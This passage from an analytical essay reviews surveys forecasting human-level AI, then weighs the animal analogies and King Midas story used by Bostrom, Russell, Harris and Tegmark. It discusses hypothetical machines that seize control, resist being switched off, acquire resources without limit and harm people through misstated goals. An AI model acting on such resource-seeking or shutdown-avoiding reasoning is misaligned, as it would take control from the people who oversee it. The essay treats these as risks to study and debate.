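Tegmark didn't name the surveys he had in mind. One was probably Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), since his own Future of Life Institute had supported it. In May and June 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

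Each respondent gave three points on a curve, for example a 10 per cent chance by one year and a 50 per cent chance by another. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s probability that the machines will exist within *t* years, and there are *n* people, the combined forecast is

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

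This average reached 10 per cent after 9 years and 50 per cent after 45 years, in 2061. It summarises widely scattered opinions and doesn't mean that most researchers expected the machines by then. The average reached 50 per cent after 30 years among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, and after 74 years among those who took it in North America.

The answers also changed with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for all occupations should be close to the date for all tasks, but the average forecast gave a 50 per cent chance for occupations only after 122 years. Respondents also put the automation of their own job, AI researcher, at 80 years or more in every region that the paper lists, although a machine that does every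 task better than people must be able to do AI research. According to the paper's regression, respondents who supplied a year for a given probability gave forecasts about 30 per cent shorter than those who supplied a probability for a given year.

The accuracy of Tegmark's claim therefore depends on which question he used. "Within decades," which he said was within the lifetime of many of his listeners, is a fair description of 45 years but not of 122. He also presented an even chance as something "most AI researchers expect."

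Grace and colleagues asked researchers to forecast 32 nearer milestones, hoping the answers would show how well researchers can predict. The researchers seem to have been much too cautious about mathematics. They estimated that a machine would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. Ten years after the survey, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Epoch AI's hardest research-level problems. The researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as fast and as well as a shop assistant in less than six years. They expected the physical chore long before the mathematics, the reverse of the order Moravec's paradox suggests.

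### Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell

In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. In it he attacked Bostrom's use of surveys and presented a poll of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never.

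Russell was among those who had answered "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the 2016 survey with Grace, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. He had reached his headline by treating 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that logic, they wrote, people should ignore climate change too. Müller and Bostrom did ask about harm, and more than half of the most cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or catastrophic.

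Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about timing, and the figures support this. The most cited authors in Bostrom's survey gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2050, and then an even chance of superintelligence within another 30 years. Most people who held that view in 2016 would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, reported that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell also found the results similar. The remaining difference is that a quarter of Etzioni's respondents chose "never", far more than in Bostrom's survey, but they were asked about superintelligence and could not express a small probability.

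Etzioni's poll is good evidence that few established researchers expected superintelligence before 2041. It can't show much else, because the answer "more than 25 years" covers both 30 years and 1,000 years, and so groups Russell with somebody like Brooks. Bostrom's book didn't depend on an early date. Dafoe and Russell quoted its statement that its argument doesn't assume a big breakthrough is near, and noted that Bostrom thought his respondents had put too little probability on late dates.

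Their other comparison was less careful. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible. But people have also been wrong in the other direction, by promising human-level AI within a few decades.

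In a conciliatory response in November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still held that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. Both sides agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

### Brooks on how predictions go wrong

Tegmark's dissenter explained his reasons in an essay published seven months before the talk. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, accepted that AGI is possible in principle, and said that he would never have worked on AI otherwise. But he thought it "far, far further away" than many commentators claimed, and that people might simply not be clever enough to build it. He blamed bad forecasts on seven mistakes:

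- People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, a rule he took from the futurist Roy Amara.
- They treat a distant technology as magic, with no limits, so that no argument can count against it.
- They see a machine perform one task and assume the wider competence that a person who did it would have.
- They use words such as "learn" and "understand" for machines as if the words meant what they mean for people.
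- They assume that exponential growth will continue.
- They imagine one new invention arriving in a world that is otherwise unchanged.
- They forget how slowly factories, vehicles and other equipment get replaced.

Brooks used iPods to show that exponential growth can stop. The storage that $400 would buy doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years at that rate would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone of 2017 had 256. Growth had stopped once people could carry all the music they owned. Similarly, METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every few months in recent years, but that trend need not continue.

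Some of Brooks's examples have aged badly. In 2017 he wrote that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student after a month of classes, and that a system able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee couldn't identify the shape of a Frisbee. Current models can do both. He was right about the systems of 2017, but the gap he described closed much faster than his tone suggested. His own account of progress allows for this. He called the success of deep learning an isolated event, thirty years in the making, that nobody had predicted. If such events are unpredictable, the next one could come early as easily as late, which supports wide uncertainty rather than confidence that AGI is remote.

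### Where the forecasts stand now

AI Impacts, which helped run the 2016 survey, has repeated it three times with nearly the same questions. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2,778 respondents in October 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. AI Impacts ran the newest round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The date for outperforming people at every task has moved again, to 2042, while the date for automating all occupations is 2098. This 56-year gap is smaller than the 77 years of 2016, but AI Impacts still can't fully explain it.

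AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for that round, and about 10 per cent of the people replied. It warned that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where it found its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found evidence that suggests this matters. They interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the people at the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that surveys of AI researchers may also have the opposite bias, by including too many people who are optimistic about their field.

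Unlike these surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes experienced forecasters and members of the public as well as AI experts. It also differs in asking for specific predictions that the institute can later score, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel's experts expected AI to have large effects on society by 2040, and that the median expert thought it would rank as a "technology of the century". This forecast doesn't give a date for AGI, because a technology can matter that much without matching people at every task.

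The table puts the main results side by side.

| When and whom | What the machines must do | Date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, four groups of experts | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016, machine-learning authors | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2016, some of the same authors | Every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |
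| 2023, AI authors | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2023, AI authors | Every occupation, as in 2016 | 2116 |
| December 2024, AI authors | Every task, as in 2016 | 2042 |
| December 2024, AI authors | Every occupation, as in 2016 | 2098 |

The loosest definitions of AGI give the earliest dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. On that definition 22 per cent thought that AGI already existed, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Yet 52 per cent thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the "wide range" of tasks in this definition is much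 less than the "every task" in the AI Impacts surveys.

Forecasting groups that specialise in AI can make even bolder predictions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

### Harris on distance in time

Harris gave no date. He attacked the reply he heard most often from AI researchers, that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. One researcher, whom he didn't name, had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris called the argument from time a complete non sequitur. He argued that superintelligence will come if progress continues, and that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely. To make 50 years look short, he showed his audience the period laid out in months, next to the lifetimes of the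 iPhone and *The Simpsons*. He also asked them to imagine Russell's message from an alien civilisation: "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready."

Serious researchers held the view he was attacking. Inverse reported that Etzioni thought malevolent AI was reasonable to consider on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, but not urgent or imminent.

Waiting is harmless only while the time until superintelligence is comfortably longer than the time needed to make it safe. Researchers who reply that superintelligence is far off don't address how long the safety work will take, so Harris was right that their reply is incomplete. But he was wrong to call it irrelevant, because someone who expects 300 years until superintelligence and 30 years of safety work has a good reason to spend today's effort elsewhere.

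The Mars remark is also more reasonable than Harris allowed. Nobody can plan sensibly for crowded Martian cities before knowing what a Martian city is like, and safety research done too early might concern the wrong kind of machine. Bostrom partly conceded this, saying that people may be able to solve some elements of the control problem only once they know the machine's design. Many researchers took a similar view in 2016. Grace and colleagues showed respondents a passage of Russell's argument about the dangers of highly advanced AI. Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable.

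The alien message is persuasive because it removes the uncertainty by promising an arrival on a given date. The surveys give only probabilities, and the predicted dates move by decades when the wording of the questions changes. Brooks had another objection to such scenarios. Aliens would land in a world unchanged from the day before, but superintelligent machines would arrive after many less capable ones, and people would have adjusted both the machines and the world along the way. How reassuring this is depends on how long the intermediate stages last and whether people use them to prepare. Dafoe and Russell's comparison with climate change is fairer than the alien one, because climate change also grows gradually and on an uncertain schedule, and most people accept that waiting for its worst effects would be foolish.

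Etzioni later proposed watching for warning signs instead of predicting dates. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists his examples, which include fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. The post argues that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before anyone could use such systems widely, though whether their solutions would work for AGI is a separate question. Warning signs help only if they leave enough time to finish the safety work, and nobody knows how much time they would leave.

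Surveys have also proved a poor basis for reassurance. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better than people within 45 years. By that forecast, 37 years would have remained at the end of 2024, but by then the researchers' estimate was 18 years.

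## Chimpanzees, gorillas, ants and rhinos

Each of the four speakers used an animal comparison to explain the danger of superintelligent AI. Bostrom chose chimpanzees, Russell gorillas, Harris ants and Tegmark the West African black rhino. In each comparison, the animal represents humans and humans represent the AI.

The speakers used the animals to support two claims. One is about power: the more intelligent party ends up deciding what happens to the less intelligent one. The other is about malice: a powerful agent can destroy a weaker one without hating it. Set out in steps, the argument about power is:

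1. People decide the fate of the other great apes.
2. They can do so because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger.
3. A machine with a similar lead over people could decide their fate.

The argument about malice is:

1. People have destroyed animals they did not hate, because the animals were in the way or had something people wanted.
2. A superintelligent machine might have goals that conflict with what people need.
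3. Such a machine could destroy people without hating them.

A listener has reason to be afraid only if they accept both arguments. People would welcome a powerful machine that shared their goals, and an indifferent machine with no power would only be a nuisance.

| Comparison | What it supports | What it leaves for the speaker to show |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's chimpanzees | Power | That intelligence alone, and not numbers or accumulated technology, gives control |
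| Russell's gorillas | Power | That people who build a machine on purpose are as helpless as ancestors who had no say |
| Harris's ants | Harm without malice | That the clash would reach people everywhere, not only on a few building sites |
| Tegmark's rhino | Both | That machines would want something people have, and that nobody could protect it |

### Bostrom's chimpanzees

Bostrom said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of Kanzi "and his pals" depends much more on people than on anything chimpanzees do. The difference in strength rules out the explanation that people simply overpowered the apes. Bostrom concluded that once superintelligence exists, humanity's fate may depend on the machine, which "at least in some scenarios" would get what it wants.

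Better brains did not give people power over chimpanzees across Africa until people also had farming, guns, roads and a far larger population. Bostrom allowed for this in the preface to *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that a modest advantage in general intelligence gave people language, technology and complex social organisation, and that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. On this account, intelligence leads to power slowly, through civilisation.

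A machine might not take so long. Russell expected machines to read everything people have written, so they would start with knowledge that took humans thousands of years to collect. But they would depend on people at first. Early humans never needed chimpanzees to feed them, while an AI system needs somebody to run the power stations and repair the computers. Harris thought that a superintelligent machine could design other machines to do any physical work. Until those machines existed, people would have a power over AI that apes never had over people.

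When Bostrom discussed switching a machine off, he asked why the chimpanzees had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", and why the Neanderthals had not either, since both had reasons to. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them. But unlike chimpanzees, who never knew they were in a contest, people can discuss a contest with machines in advance. Neanderthals made tools and used fire, so they are a closer match for us, but scientists still disagree about why they disappeared. Climate and small numbers may have mattered as much as any difference in intelligence.

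Bostrom warned against thinking of AI as a person about a minute after his chimpanzee example. The example did not quite conflict with the warning, because he used the apes only to show how much a machine might be able to do. But a listener could easily take more from it than he intended, and imagine a machine that has a human character and so treats people as people have treated apes.

Russell later used chimpanzees to answer Kelly's objection that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. In an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he noted that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, which Russell called "cold comfort" for the chimpanzees.

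This is a good reply to Kelly, who had hoped the worry would disappear if there were no single scale of intelligence. Chimpanzees depend on people whether or not such a scale exists. But the reply doesn't settle which human abilities gave people this power. If language and teaching did, a machine would need to be good at those, and a superhuman memory for digits would give it no power over anybody.

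### Russell's gorillas

Russell used gorillas to add that a species can lose control to something it produced. In his talk, he showed a group of gorillas meeting to discuss whether producing humans had been a good idea and concluding that it was a terrible one. In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) defined the gorilla problem as the question of whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. He wrote that gorillas have essentially no future beyond the one people allow them.

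The joke gives the gorillas' ancestors a choice they never had. They did not design humans, choose human goals or run any tests first, and Russell conceded in the book that they created humans "accidentally, to be sure". They weren't modern gorillas, either. They were the common ancestors of both species, so gorillas are humans' cousins, not their creators. AI developers, by contrast, decide what to build, how to train it and whether to release it.

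Both Bostrom and Russell counted this difference in people's favour. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a notice of Bostrom's book, repeats his sentence about the gorillas and then his reason for hope, that "we get to make the first move." Russell wrote that people have some say over AI, as they would not over a visit from aliens. Unlike real gorillas, people can hold the kind of meeting he pictured, and they can do so before the machines exist. That helps only if they know what to ask for, because people can design a machine deliberately and still design it badly.

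The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) later used the phrase to open an essay for Project Syndicate, a site that distributes commentary to newspapers. He argued that an intelligence able to marginalise humanity is as plausible as human evolution. Evolution shows that one line of descent can far surpass another, but it is a weaker guide to how likely this is with AI. Natural selection had no aim and took millions of years, while companies are deliberately working towards more capable machines. Their effort could make the outcome more likely than Campanella's comparison implies, or easier to avoid.

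### Harris's ants

Harris said people sometimes take care not to harm ants, for instance by stepping over them on the pavement. But when ants seriously conflict with a human goal, such as constructing the building he was speaking in, "we annihilate them without a qualm". TED used the image in its description of the talk, and Davey quoted it near the top of his summary.

The ant example shows that harm does not require hatred. It does not support Harris's stronger claim that "the slightest divergence" between a machine's goals and ours could destroy us. Human goals differ from those of ants in almost every respect, yet ants are still abundant, even in cities. People destroy them in places where the conflict is serious, as Harris's wording allowed. To end humanity, a machine would need projects that took up nearly all the land or energy that people depend on.

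In his book, Russell argued that this might happen because computing power and knowledge are useful for almost any objective, so a machine might go on acquiring them without limit. If he is right, people would be in its way everywhere. But his argument is about how machines pursue goals, and the comparison with ants is no evidence for it.

People also kill ants without a qualm partly because they think ants feel very little. Many of the same people would object to a building project that killed gorillas. So the stronger party's behavior depends on what it cares about as well as on the size of the gap in intelligence. Harris could fairly answer that a machine may not care about anything in the way people do, and that nobody should count on its sympathy, but that depends on how people build the machine.

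Ants come up again in arguments about whether a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them. A common reply is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who led the 2016 survey of researchers, thought this reply was broadly wrong because ants could do many jobs that people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase pests off crops, dig small tunnels and look for leaks behind walls.

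Grace worked out the price of one such job. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She allowed $5 in case the ants wanted more than subsistence. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If they take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram animal, they move about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour.

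According to Grace, people don't hire ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what the job is or promise them payment, and an ant may not have the memory to keep its side of a bargain. Even a threat could benefit both sides if ants understood it, because a colony could leave a kitchen before anybody put down poison. AI systems can talk to people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply to trade between AI systems and people.

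She also saw one way our position is worse than the ants'. Ants can do things that people can't, but machines may eventually do everything better than people. Trade could still be worthwhile then, because of comparative advantage, but her sums suggest a limit. The colony is worth hiring because it lives on $3 of sugar a day. A person needs much more land, water and energy, and a machine with other uses for them might not gain enough from the work to justify supplying them. A machine strong enough to take what it wanted would not have to pay at all, unless it depended on people's willing work.

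### Tegmark's rhino

In the transcript on Amara, Tegmark says the real threat from AGI is competence, not the malice of "silly Hollywood movies". The people who wiped out the rhino were not "evil rhinoceros haters", he says, but they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals that weren't aligned with theirs. To avoid the rhinos' position, he adds, people have to make machines understand, adopt and retain human goals.

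This rhino is the only one of the four animals that is extinct, which makes it the most alarming case. Poachers killed the rhinos for their horns, whereas the ants die because their anthill is where somebody wants to build. The parallel for people would be a machine that wants something they have. That isn't far-fetched, since people own land, power stations and computers, but it is a different danger from a machine that hardly notices them.

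Tegmark's "we" also includes people who disagreed about the rhino. A small number of people killed rhinos or traded in the horn, while governments banned the trade and conservationists tried to stop it. Most people had nothing against the rhino, but it died out anyway. Similarly, even if most advanced AI systems are friendly, a few that are not might be enough to cause human extinction.

Intelligence alone does not explain the rhino's extinction. People were just as much more intelligent than the southern white rhino, which hunters had reduced to a small remnant by about 1900, but protection then brought it back in the thousands. Greater intelligence allowed people to wipe out a rhino population or save it, and the outcome depended on what they wanted and whether anyone enforced the protection.

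### Earlier versions

The comparison with animals is much older than these talks. In *Human Compatible*, Russell traced it to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has banned machines after a civil war. One side warned that machines would come to rank as far above people as people rank above "the beasts of the field". Turing mentioned the book in Manchester in 1951, when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

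Others have welcomed the prospect. Russell quoted Moravec, who imagined a cyberspace full of "unhuman superminds" whose affairs would be as far beyond human concerns as ours are beyond those of bacteria. Russell thought this was a mistake because value depends on conscious experience. If there were no humans, or other conscious beings whose experience matters to us, he thought nothing of value would be happening.

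Stephen Hawking used the ant comparison before Harris did. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a teacher asked him what to tell students about AI. He answered, "The real risk with AI isn’t malice but competence," according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the exchange. He then described someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. The news agency UPI (2015) reported these remarks on 8 October 2015, eight months before Harris's talk. The passage appeared again in Hawking's last writings, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

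Tegmark's rhino passage closely follows Hawking's. Both men contrast malice with competence, mention an imaginary hater of the animal and end by hoping that people won't be in the animal's position. The two had published a joint article about AI in 2014 with Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek.

### The wish to dominate

Some critics think all four comparisons fail because humans evolved and machines did not. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, but no such process has shaped AI, so intelligence in a machine can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

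LeCun developed the point in a later social media post, reported by the news site The Decoder. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people in every domain, but thought humans would remain the "apex species". He argued that the smartest people don't dominate the rest, and that a politician's staff are often cleverer than the politician. In his view, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate because they live in social hierarchies, while orangutans are clever too but don't live in groups and lack the drive. He took the same view in a report on his new company, AMI Labs, by the Indian news site ThePrint, saying that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige.

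This is a strong objection to the view that intelligence produces ambition, but none of the four speakers claimed that. A builder has no wish to rule ants. The orangutan example doesn't help LeCun much either. Orangutans may have no urge to dominate, but their future depends on people as much as gorillas' does, and people clear their forests to grow crops, not to gain prestige. The politician's staff obey for reasons such as pay, law and the risk of losing their jobs. The two sides disagree about whether people would have a comparable hold over a superintelligent machine.

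In his 2019 article, Russell answered both LeCun and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who had accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell replied that it doesn't matter whether engineers build in the drives that evolution gave animals. A machine planning how to achieve an objective would seek to stay switched on and acquire resources anyway, because both would help it succeed.

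That answer assumes a machine that has a definite objective and plans far enough ahead to see what threatens it. With such a machine, LeCun's point that intelligence will serve the goals we set is reassuring only if those goals are good. Machines may also be more dangerous in one respect because they did not evolve. People spare some animals out of a sympathy that evolved for family and friends, and a machine would lack that sympathy unless its makers trained it in or it learned it from human writing.

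### What an analogy can prove

The anthill is a counterexample to the belief that only hostile agents are dangerous, and the chimpanzee is a counterexample to the belief that the stronger animal always wins. Russell's reply to Kelly also uses a counterexample. These refutations were worth making because Harris and Tegmark were both arguing against the film version of the danger, in which robots turn evil.

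The speakers chose animals that humans had harmed, but examples cannot show how likely such harm is. Dogs, rats and pigeons also live alongside a far more intelligent species, and they are numerous. Chickens are even more numerous, though only because people eat them. Hawking gave a gentler example in his Reddit session, which Quartz's *Robots aren’t just taking our jobs, they’re making society more unequal* quotes. To show that something can become more intelligent than its ancestors, he pointed out that humans surpassed their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents, who were not harmed by his intelligence.

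The four animal examples also provide less evidence than they seem to, because humans are the stronger party in each. Together they show how one species, with its own appetites and sympathies, has treated several others. A machine could be more ruthless than people or much kinder. The Economist ended its review of Bostrom's book with a remark about "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth". The phrase makes the comparison seem closer than it is, because a machine need not reproduce, compete for food or inherit its drives as a species does.

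Of the speakers, Russell relied least on his animal comparison. In *Human Compatible* he wrote that drastic responses to thinking machines, such as destroying them all as Butler's characters do, reflect "inchoate fears". If people had only unease to go on, he thought, the only plausible response would be to curtail AI research. He did not want that and did not expect governments or companies to agree to it, so he looked for the reason better AI might turn out badly. He did the same in his TED talk, spending less than a minute on gorillas before asking what exactly the problem was and turning to King Midas.

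## King Midas and the wrongly stated goal

In the Greek myth, King Midas asks a god to let everything he touches turn to gold, and the god agrees. Bostrom and Russell both told the story to show that a powerful machine could ruin people by giving them what they had asked for. The animal comparisons rest on the assumption that a machine's goals might differ from ours, and the Midas story gives a reason why they might, even if the builders mean well.

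Bostrom gave two examples before turning to Midas. In the first, an AI has the goal of making humans smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds that it can meet the goal more effectively by taking control of the world and sticking electrodes into people's faces so that they grin all the time. In the second, the goal is to solve a hard mathematical problem. A superintelligent machine might turn the whole planet into a computer to increase its thinking capacity, and it would have a reason to act against people, because they could stop it from finishing. Bostrom called these "cartoon examples" and didn't expect things to go wrong in these ways. His general point was that anyone who builds a powerful process to maximise an objective should make sure the objective includes everything they care about. Midas's wish didn't, and his daughter and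 his food turned to gold.

Russell began with Wiener's 1960 warning to be sure of the purpose we put into a machine. He said King Midas could equally have given that warning. In Russell's version, the king's food, drink and relatives turn to gold and he dies "in misery and starvation". Russell called the mistake of stating an objective that doesn't match what we want "the King Midas problem".

Stuart Russell had used the Midas story before his TED talk. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) quoted him on a robot that pursues its objective brilliantly "to the destruction of mankind" because the objective is wrong. Conn's own example was a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot recognize that its owner wants a clean floor. If a kitten leaves a mess on the carpet, the machine smears it all over the living room. The damage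 is limited only because a vacuum cleaner can't do much.

### From a small omission to a disaster

The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. An optimising machine looks through the outcomes it can bring about for the one that scores highest on its objective.
2. The objective leaves out some things that people care about, because nobody can list them all.
3. Some of those things use land, energy or other resources that could raise the score.
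4. The machine gives those things up for any gain in score, however small, because they count for nothing.
5. A more capable machine has more outcomes to choose from, so it can give up more.

Leaving something out of a machine's goal does harm only when the machine competes with people for resources. A chess program's objective omits everything except chess, but damaging the rest of the world wouldn't help the program win. Bostrom's examples therefore need a machine that can use resources anywhere on the planet, because nearly everything people care about is made of something such a machine could use.

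The mathematics example is slightly weaker than the one about smiles, because the machine could stop once it solved the problem. Bostrom's machine keeps going because a bigger computer is a better way to reach the solution. The builders could add limits, such as making the machine use one computer and give up after a week. These would help a good deal, but the builders would still have to think of the right ones.

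Wiener gave an example that is simple enough to put into numbers. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and the owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that nobody is buying the bottles. To invent some figures, suppose the factory can sell up to 100,000 bottles a month at 50 cents each, and each one costs 30 cents to make. The owner wants profit, but the program counts bottles. If the factory makes *q* thousand bottles in a month, the profit in thousands of dollars is

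0.5 × min(*q*, 100) − 0.3 × *q*

where min(*q*, 100) means whichever of the two numbers is smaller.

| Bottles made in a month | Bottles sold | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $20,000 |
| 110,000 | 100,000 | $17,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | −$10,000 |
| 400,000 | 100,000 | −$70,000 |

Up to 100,000 bottles, each extra bottle adds 20 cents to the profit, so the program does what the owner wants. Beyond that, each extra bottle loses 30 cents. If the owner had tested the program on old machinery that could make only 80,000 bottles a month, he would have found nothing wrong until he bought better machinery. Bostrom's smiling AI follows the same pattern, behaving charmingly until it becomes powerful.

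The owner could tell the program to maximise profit instead. That would fix this fault, but the program might then save money by skipping safety checks or dumping waste into a river. Factory owners can usually correct such mistakes one at a time, but Bostrom and Russell worried about a machine that people would have only one chance to get right.

### Wiener's fables

Russell left out the opening condition when he quoted Wiener's sentence from the Science article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). The warning applies when people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts too fast and irrevocably for them to learn what is happening in time.

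Russell discussed the off switch next, so he hadn't forgotten the condition, but a listener who remembers only the famous half will miss how much depends on it. A factory owner who checks his warehouse after one month at 200,000 bottles has lost $10,000. If he checks after six months, he has lost $60,000 and has 600,000 bottles that nobody wants. Midas's fate also depends on whether he can undo his mistake. Russell's Midas starves because he can't take the wish back, whereas in the Roman poet Ovid's version he survives because the god lets him wash the gift away in a river.

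Wiener thought machines could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, and he worried mainly about their speed. He was impressed by programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, but he thought the brain would remain better at some level for a long time. An operator who gets information too late can't use his power to stop a machine, because he doesn't know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned before finding the right spell if he had needed to look it up in his master's library.

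He also imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing "national survival".

The article doesn't mention Midas. Wiener preferred W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He had used the story as early as *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), an essay that The New York Times asked for but didn't print. The newspaper published excerpts more than 60 years later, and the website Beyond THC reproduces them. The essay warns that a machine will do what people ask, even if they should have asked for something else. Arbesman's *The Monkey's Paw,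 Norbert Wiener* quotes a later passage in which Wiener returned to the paw and the difficulty of having to ask it "the right questions in advance".

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener divided decision-making machines into two types. A machine that can't learn is completely literal-minded, like the monkey's paw. A machine that learns is more like the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, who has ideas of his own and no obligation to decide as people would. The golden touch is like the monkey's paw because it can't learn anything about the king. Modern AI systems do learn, so the genie is the better comparison, although neither Bostrom nor Russell told that story.

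### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker had listed AI among overblown fears in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In an essay the following year, Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, turned to the Midas problem in particular. He described an AI that floods a town because somebody told it to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, and one that puts everybody on a dopamine drip to maximise happiness. He called such scenarios "self-refuting", because they need two unlikely things to be true:

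- People are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.
- The AI is brilliant enough to rewire brains, but stupid enough to misunderstand a simple instruction.

Pinker argued that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, and that engineers couldn't leave them out by accident. In another passage, reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he called a machine that pursued paperclips and ignored everything else "artificially stupid". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thought the paperclip story was unrealistic and called the fear of it "sorcerer's apprentice terror".

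Pinker's point about misunderstanding doesn't fit Bostrom's examples. The AI with the electrodes hasn't misunderstood what people meant. The one with the mathematical problem treats people as threats because it expects them to object, which requires it to understand them fairly well. Knowing what they want helps it predict their resistance, but it has no reason to do what they want. Similarly, salespeople on commission may know that their employer wants satisfied customers and still sell people things they don't need.

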